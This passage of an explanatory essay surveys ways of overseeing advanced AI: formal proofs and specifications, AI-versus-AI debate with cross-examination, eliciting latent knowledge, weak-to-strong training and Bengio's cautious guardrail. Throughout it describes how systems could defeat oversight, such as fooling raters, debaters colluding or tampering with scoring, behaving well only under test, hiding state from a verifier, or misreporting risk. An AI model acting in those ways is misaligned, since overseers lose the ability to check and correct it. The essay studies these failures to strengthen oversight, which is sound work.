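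Other gaps are easier to spot. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers that October, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily be misled. Formal checking is still worth having, because a sign error has forced the retraction of three papers that came without Lean code.

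A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they do not correspond. An AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, even if the translation changes the argument's meaning. This does no harm to an overseer who needs only the theorem, as long as the formal statement is right. It matters if people approve a system after reading a plain-English argument for its safety that differs from the one the kernel checked.

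The position also depends on specifications being short enough to read, and some are not. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the expert-checked library. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system was able to prove it.

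That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false and unprovable. It doesn't help with a new safety specification, where an easy proof may mean only that the specification requires too little. Even in mathematics, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from 32 participants, favors using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries of definitions.

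### Defining harm

Harm has no agreed formal definition, and people who try to write one have to decide whether it includes a lost job, a broken promise or a belief someone was talked into. Dalrymple would leave most of these out of his specification, which would describe only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. It would cover the whole course of events, so a good result would not justify whatever led to it. It would also require success with a probability of, say, 98 per cent and no more, because a system told to maximise that probability can always raise it a little by gaining more power.

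Dalrymple concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify. A commenter on his list gave the example of AI-driven propaganda that leaves everybody effectively insane. To rule that out, a specification would have to distinguish propaganda from honest persuasion. Dalrymple replied that his system would accept only technical arguments from a superintelligent AI that a proposed controller meets the specification. People would settle the moral questions beforehand, with help from AI assistants no smarter than a human. He would also penalise plans that push the world far from the course it would have taken without the AI. The commenter asked how anyone would define "far", when every useful action has countless side effects. The penalty cannot go into a formal specification until somebody supplies that definition.

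Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued that people who build things that have to work write down what those things must do. He thinks people worried about AI make a serious mistake when they dismiss the idea of doing the same for AI, even if it takes 300 pages. Developers already write long documents on how their chatbots should respond to requests for medical advice or help with weapons.

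Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, disagreed. His colleagues could specify a sensor because they knew exactly what they wanted from it: a measurement every so many milliseconds, with limited noise and drift. Nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos when he founded Amazon in 1994, because Amazon's later cloud-computing business did not yet exist even as an idea. Companies will want an AI that can do what Bezos did precisely because nobody can tell it in advance what to do.

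Byrnes argues that it wouldn't be enough for the document to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law, because nobody knows how to engineer an AI that reliably obeys that rule either. He still regards Achiam's standard of a precise specification, a deep understanding of the system and thorough testing as the least that people should demand of a machine that has to work the first time. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write it. Both men's arguments favour starting with something like ARIA's firewall, whose job somebody can describe. They disagree about whether success there would teach anyone how to specify an AI that runs a company.

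Dalrymple has another reason to want people to audit specifications rather than outcomes. When developers train a system on people's ratings of how its plans seem to turn out, the system gains by fooling the raters. If people judge only the specification, the system gains nothing by fooling them about the plan. He would still show them simulated consequences, but only to help them notice safety requirements they had forgotten. Auditing the specification protects the overseer as long as the system being judged doesn't help write it. That may be hard to ensure if the specification is thousands of lines long and people need AI to draft it.

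### When the world model is wrong

Another commenter doubted that any method could verify a plan against a model of the whole world, because such a model would have far too many possible states. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing methods to scale either, and thinks the hardest part is building the framework for such models. But he argues that failing to verify a plan would be safe. If the AI can't find a tight enough proof, its plan never leaves the isolated computer, and people lose only the plan's benefits.

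A wrong model is worse because the proof still succeeds. If a relay in the incubator jams and the plate adds three degrees every minute, the temperature climbs to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25 degrees above the target, passing the cultures' limit in the third minute. The certificate is still valid because the equations describe an incubator whose relay never jams.

Ammann would guard against this by comparing the system's behavior with the model's predictions as it runs. After one minute the incubator would be three degrees too warm instead of the predicted two, and a backup controller could cut the power before the cultures were at risk. This monitoring works when a fault shows up in a measurement early enough to act on. It may miss an AI that talks a million people into a false belief, because nobody has a model of persuasion good enough to predict what the measurements should be.

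## The case for letting people check with help from competing AI systems

A formal proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has written one for a fair contract or an honest summary. But people can recognise many unfair clauses when somebody points them out. Supporters of debate want to build on that ability by having two AI systems compete to expose each other's errors. Human judgement remains the criterion, but a person settles only the point on which the systems finally disagree. The overseer can use their help without trusting either system, because each gains by showing the other is wrong.

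### Interactive proofs

The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept a true statement and very probably reject a false one (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*).

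Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always tell, but otherwise he has to guess. If she repeats the test twenty times and he is right every time, she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference, because his chance of guessing right that often is about one in a million.

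### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover who argues against the first. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

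In the paper's example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but the debate follows a single path through it. Similarly, a novice who could never choose the moves in a game of Go can see who won by counting the score at the end.

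Human verdicts supply the reward in training. Irving and colleagues expected people to have too little time to judge every debate, so they suggested using a reward model to judge most of them. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

### Why taking turns helps the judge

To work out how much a judge gains from debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible.

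Without help, the judge can answer only the questions that H can work out directly. If one AI supplies a solution x, such as the factors of a large number, the judge can also settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" With two AIs, Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and the question becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The question is whether there is a move x that the judge, H, accepts for every reply y. If replies are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, too many for the judge to try. But if any reply defeats x, a Bob who plays perfectly will find it, so the judge needs to read only one reply. Each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every" to the questions the judge can settle.

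When the number of turns can grow polynomially with n, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues proved that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a question with alternating "there is" and "for every".

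Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. Bob makes her split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
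| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, Alice claims that 63 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and notice that 63 is 7 × 9. The same method works on any long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until a single step is left. The memory must be small enough for the judge to read, which is why the theorem limits memory but not time.

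For numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would need only 200 splits. But Bob has to know the true counts, and finding them would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Why one prover is not enough

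In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover, with no competitor, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but his method requires the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. Whether a clause is fair depends on what people think of it, and nobody can write down the program that produces their opinion. Theorists therefore represent people by a human-judgement oracle, a black box that returns a person's answer to a simple question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult this oracle, but the theorem about debate still holds.

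For example, suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if all of them are fair. An AI claims that they all are, but one clause is unfair. If a person reads ten clauses chosen at random, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the unfair one is among them. A rival AI that has read the contract can point to the unfair clause, so the person has to read only that one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State, to illustrate the danger. A few phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them didn't notice. Supporters of debate would have an equally skilled opponent of Moses read every draft.

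### Cross-examination

A debate that examines only one part of an argument lets a dishonest debater change her answer depending on which part is challenged. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, when there are really four. If Bob disputes the first half, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Either list looks right, and because the judge sees only one, he can't tell that she is counting 5 in both halves.

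Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described a remedy called cross-examination in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), which covers research at OpenAI. Bob may question an earlier copy of Alice, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and quote its answer. He could ask one copy for the first list and another for the second, and show that Alice counted 5 twice.

In a simple version of cross-examination, Alice commits to the whole computation before Bob replies. The computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits (0s or 1s). An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. For example, suppose a circuit has four inputs, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Gate A is the AND of the first two inputs, gate B is the AND of the last two, and gate C, which gives the final result, is the OR of A and B. The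 correct values are A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1.

1. Alice wants the judge to believe that the result is 0. She writes out a value for every gate: A = 0, B = 0, C = 0.
2. Bob points to gate B.
3. The judge reads Alice's value for B and the two inputs to that gate. Both inputs are 1, so B should be 1, and Alice loses.

Alice could have given the right value for B, but then C would have been wrong, since 0 OR 1 is 1. If the result is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, because if every gate were right, the result would be right too. If Alice is honest, Bob has no faulty gate to point to.

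Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide it correctly. In a circuit of s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to say which gate Bob means. The judge then reads the gate's value and its two inputs, so the total is at most

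log₂ s + 3

For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one more.

Their main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem with O(log n) queries, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n for an n-bit input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length that may depend on n but not on the particular input.

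The proof that debate can decide everything in the class with so few queries applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. A debate about a PSPACE problem already has a polynomial-time judge. Alice writes out that judge's calculation gate by gate, Bob points to a gate he says is wrong, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the original calculation takes n³ gates for an input of n bits, the new judge reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits, or about 63 when n is one million.

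The proof in the other direction counts the places a judge could look. Each bit the judge reads can send the judge to one of two places next, so k queries can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places in all, which is polynomial in n when k is O(log n). The debaters can leave out everything else, and the advice can specify where the judge looks next.

The same count shows that a judge needs at least about 20 queries for any problem whose answer can depend on each of a million input bits. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for such inputs however hard the problem is, but that figure is the minimum, and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it.

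These numbers also make the judge's job sound easier than it would be for a person, because they are counts of bits, and a person settling a contract dispute has to read and understand a clause. Alice still has to write out all one million gates, and everyone has to agree beforehand on what each gate should do. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem.

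### Doubly-efficient debate

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a lying debater might win because refuting the lie takes too long. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published protocols that address this. They call the protocols doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. When people's answers are consistent, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however large T is.

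The basic protocol is cross-examination in which some steps are human judgements. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Alice does this and records every step, including her prediction of whether a person would call each study flawed. If Bob objects that she wrongly discarded a study, human raters check only that judgement.

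Raters often disagree, so Alice predicts a probability instead, such as a 75 per cent chance that a rater would call the study flawed. A random draw then decides, with that probability, whether the study counts as flawed. Irving and colleagues had left open how to stop a liar from choosing the draws. If Alice reports that a hundred coin tosses all came up heads, each result is plausible on its own, but the chance of a hundred heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰.

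In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random even if only one of them chose at random.

When raters disagree, the judge may need a great many answers. The number grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in the raters' opinions. If K is 1, the paper's protocol has the judge collect roughly 20 million answers, because it tests Alice's probability to within one part in 600. The figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a Lean version of the proof uses different constants. Even so, a fixed number of human judgements can be far more than anyone could collect.

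The protocol also requires Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. The judge reads very little of it, but Bob must be able to challenge any step. If Alice devises the plan as well as carrying it out, she must write down the plan, a step-by-step justification of it, and a record of its execution.

Putting an AI's reasoning into a form people can check may be impossible for the tasks where overseers most need help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. Checking the rule might require an argument as long as the data. If the human-checkable version of a calculation grows with the square of the AI's own version, a million steps become a trillion. Debaters could try to expand only the part in dispute, but this allows obfuscated arguments, which are false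 arguments broken into steps so that nobody can feasibly find the faulty one.

### What a human judge has to assume

When Bob raises no objection, either Alice is right or Bob has missed something. The 2018 and 2026 theorems rule out the second possibility by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. A human judge can't rule it out, so an unchallenged answer is only as reliable as Bob's ability to find mistakes. Irving and colleagues would train one model to play both sides so that Alice can't win just by being more capable, but this doesn't help when a flaw is easier to hide than to find. The 2023 result doesn't require unlimited computing power, but it applies only to arguments that Alice can write out in full.

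The theorems also assume that the person answers each simple question correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Real judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate may end on a question full of terms they don't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about "free functors". A judge who has no idea what these are might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at judging such questions.

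Mistakes that most people share are harder to deal with than random slips, which a vote among several judges can reduce. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute warns that debaters may steer towards the questions people get wrong. If people answer 99 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, a dishonest debater can look for an argument that ends in one of the other 1 per cent. The institute suggests letting Bob overwrite the person's answers to a small fraction of questions, so that Alice can win only with an argument that survives such errors. But this requires an estimate of how often people err, and their error rate on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of their error rate on the strange ones that trained debaters would reach.

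Asking for more checks can also make a person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. If each check has an even chance of missing a false claim, ten independent checks would let one through only about once in a thousand times. But if the person carries out each check correctly only 98 per cent of the time, a true claim has just an 82 per cent chance of passing all ten without a mistake.

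Debate also fails if the opponents collude. Debate makes the two AIs rivals by rewarding one at the other's expense, and Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both for apparent honesty could lead them to agree on the same lie. A capable system might also tamper with the scoring so that both sides win. The judge would see two AIs agreeing, which is also what the judge would see if both were telling the truth. Collusion is most dangerous after training, when the 2023 proposal would run debates without people and accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

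Chen and colleagues try to avoid the problem by going back to a single prover. Their method works for robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. If changing 1 per cent of the answers can't alter the result, a lying prover has to falsify more than that to alter it, and checking 300 answers at random will catch the lie about 95 per cent of the time. The method doesn't work for the contract with one unfair clause, because a single answer decides the result.

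*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient version of this approach. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI and restores it before each question, so the AI can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In a test that used a small image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times. Without the protocol, the largest computation would have needed 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

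Finally, the problem has to break down into questions that a person can answer separately. Two clauses may each look harmless but be unfair together, so Bob must be able to show the judge both. Many decisions also depend on weighing several kinds of evidence. Irving and colleagues propose letting one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They don't know whether this works in general, though it works perfectly when the considerations simply add up. A sound argument may also depend on a way of reasoning that people don't yet understand, and the debater might be unable to convince the judge that the reasoning is valid.

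When a debate can't settle a question in the time available, Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. An overseer who gets this result for a risky plan can withhold approval. But the reward has to be hard to earn, because debaters who can always win by claiming ignorance will never answer anything.

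## The case for trusting criteria that only the system can compute

Debate works only if the dispute can be reduced to a question that a person can answer, which may be impossible for some dangers. An AI that designs proteins might predict from thousands of faint statistical regularities that a new protein is toxic, even though a chemist would not recognise any of them as a reason. Overseers who accept only warnings they can check would have to ignore this one. On the most permissive view, whether an action goes ahead should depend on the AI's own estimate of harm. Pilots flying through cloud do something similar when they trust their instruments over their sense of balance, because they can feel level while the aircraft is turning.

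*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a reason to expect more such cases. It suggests that a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may be much easier to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If predicting is generally easier than explaining, AI systems will come to predict many dangers that nobody can explain.

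An AI guard that catches 95 of every 100 harmful actions is better than a human reviewer who catches 60, even if nobody can follow the guard's reasons. Supporters therefore don't have to claim that the AI is infallible, but somebody does have to measure how many harmful actions it catches.

### Calibration and what it assumes

People trust many instruments they don't understand because someone has calibrated them. A technician puts a thermometer in melting ice and then in boiling water, marks 0 and 100, and trusts it in between. Overseers could calibrate an AI's estimates in a similar way. They would collect cases whose outcomes people can check and see whether the events the AI rated 10 per cent likely occurred about a tenth of the time. If so, they would also trust its estimates in cases nobody can check.

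The argument assumes that whatever made the instrument accurate on the checked cases still works on the unchecked ones. A mercury thermometer calibrated at 0 and 100°C is useless at −60°C, because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Physicists can state that limit because they know how mercury behaves, but nobody can yet state the corresponding limit for a neural network.

Suppose a share s of cases lies outside the range that people can check. The overall error rate is then

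error = (1 − s) × error inside the range + s × error outside it

If the overseer can't check 2 per cent of the AI's actions and the error rate among the rest is 0.1 per cent, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. More testing of the actions the overseer can check hardly narrows that range. The unchecked 2 per cent may also include most of the actions for which the overseer needed the AI's help.

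Bengio warns in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that an AI could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. He would therefore estimate the risk of each action as it comes up, instead of relying on spot checks. The overseer then needs a reason to trust the system that makes those estimates.

### The diamond in the vault

Writing for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video the model rates highly. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the video. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond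 for a convincing fake can therefore rate as highly as one that stops the thief.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. The "latent knowledge" of the title is information like this, which shapes the system's predictions without appearing in its output. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, called the reporter, which would use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Trainers can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

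At least two reporters would perform perfectly in training. A direct translator translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Yes | Yes |
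| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and nobody could detect the tampering | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't label, so either would pass calibration. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

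Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that checks for all hundred flaws gets it right, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

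These worst-case arguments show that training could produce the human simulator, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a network would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the thief's shoes.

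The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the center's later approach, which aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts a safe diamond from cases where it predicts tampering by examining how it reaches the prediction. The overseer would get an alarm if the network predicted a visible diamond for a different reason than it did in the trusted cases. This would test the assumption behind calibration directly, like checking whether the mercury in a thermometer is still liquid.

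### Weak supervisors and strong models

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment on whether a model can learn to do better than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they used a small model in place of the human overseer and trained a much stronger model on its imperfect labels. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

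The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

Students consistently beat their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers achieved this by adding a training term that favoured confident answers even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. Students recovered much less of the gap on the task of a reward model, predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

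The results support the hope that a strong model can learn what its supervisor meant as well as what its supervisor said. But both the student's score and the ceiling require correct answers, so an overseer can't calculate the PGR for questions nobody can check. Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors because it learns from so much human text, and a model that imitates human errors well is a human simulator.

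In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no outside supervision and fine-tuned a model on its own labels, which were chosen so that each was predictable from the others. On tests of truthfulness and of checking mathematics, this worked as well as training on correct labels. It failed when the researchers wanted the model to judge poems by an arbitrary preference for those about the sun. The method brings out concepts that are already prominent in the model, so an overseer would have to hope that the relevant concept of harm is one of them.

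### The most cautious plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, would deal with unfamiliar cases by having the AI consider many explanations of its data and act on the most worrying plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the danger if it goes by the highest estimate of harm, whereas an average may be too low because the other members outvote the one who is right.

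Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the system weighs each theory τ by Bayes' rule. After data D, the theory's plausibility is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ) is the prior of theory τ, meaning its weight before any data, and P(D | τ) is the probability of the data under that theory. The system ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then blocks an action if the chance of harm under any remaining theory is above a limit. The following invented example has four theories about one action.

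| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

With α at 0.05, theory C stays because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and theory D drops out because 0.02 is less than 0.05. The cautious estimate is therefore 20 per cent, while the plausibility-weighted average over all four theories is about 4 per cent. A 5 per cent limit would allow the action under the average but block it under the cautious estimate.

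Bengio and colleagues prove that if τ* is the true theory and α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ)

for every action and situation x, at every time, where the maximum is over the theories that the system keeps. The proof follows the number 1 / P(τ* | D). When τ* generates the data, the expected value of this number never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever growing a hundredfold, a trader could buy at the start, wait for that moment to sell, and profit on average. That can't happen with a price that never rises in expectation. So with probability at least 99 per cent, the true theory always keeps more than a hundredth of its prior, or at least never falls below it. With δ at 0.01, that is more than α, so the true theory stays on the list, and the highest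 estimate on the list can't be lower than its own.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list of theories and to have some prior weight. The list may be infinite, as long as the theories can be numbered. The data need not be independent. If they are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the system can use a simpler rule and pick the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm, which is D in the example. That theory's estimate is high enough once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is needed.

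The guarantee requires the system to be cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the overseer wants 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million. Bengio's later work suggests a prior that favours short descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long, about the length of a text message, starts at roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The system would then have to keep theories with almost no support, some of which may predict harm from nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the plausibilities.

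One experiment tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers and 1,024 theories about which features make a lever pay. A payout above a set amount blew up the machine, and each game lasted at most 25 pulls. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to 0. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment also showed that a safe limit for one action can be far too high for a long series of them. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk make an explosion about 93 per cent likely.

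The cautious rule partly solves the vault problem. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when sensors record harm make the same predictions as long as the sensors work, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the rule keeps both theories and doesn't have to choose between them. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided tampering is harm under the theory of when harm occurs.

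### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The guardrail can be no more reliable than the probabilities it receives. A system with goals of its own might report a low risk to get an action approved. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a predictor that has no such goals. The paper presents requirements and arguments for this design, called Scientist AI, but not a finished system. In the paper, "honest" means calibrated and not strategic, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

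The training data must separate facts from things people have said. For example, it can record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but only as a fact about the society. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts about the world. Whenever a source makes a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, because the truth helps to explain what many sources say. People can then ask the predictor whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

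In terms of the vault example, this is an attempt to train a direct translator. But "the claim is true" could come to mean "a well-informed person would believe it". Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning because that meaning has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and sources from many fields at once. They treat this as an assumption to test, and acknowledge that the system might have knowledge it can't put into words.

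Scientist AI requires a training objective with a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the prior and a fixed set of data. Nothing in training may reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers kept whichever version of a predictor had the best record after release, they might keep one that confidently forecast bank runs, because depositors who read the forecast would withdraw their money and make it come true. Scientist AI rules out this kind of selection, and developers can use observations made after release only as data for a later training run. The predictor can still answer questions about what would happen if a bank-run forecast were published.

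Separate code, which people can audit, controls the release of answers. It withholds an answer if, by the predictor's estimate, giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor compared with giving no answer.

The argument for the predictor's accuracy is that its answers should approach the probabilities that the data support as computing power increases. Overconfident answers should then become rare. The formal result assumes this convergence for the questions people actually ask, and it still allows an overconfident answer to a rare question. Bengio stresses that more computing power should improve the estimates of risk, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe, more powerful systems are more dangerous.

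The safety argument concerns predictors that haven't yet converged. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, the measure of how far their answers are from the ideal. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The risk is at most C × R, because a share that is no higher than C × R in every band is also no higher overall. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. The argument depends on C and R being small.

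For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users. For that harm to happen, the predictor has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

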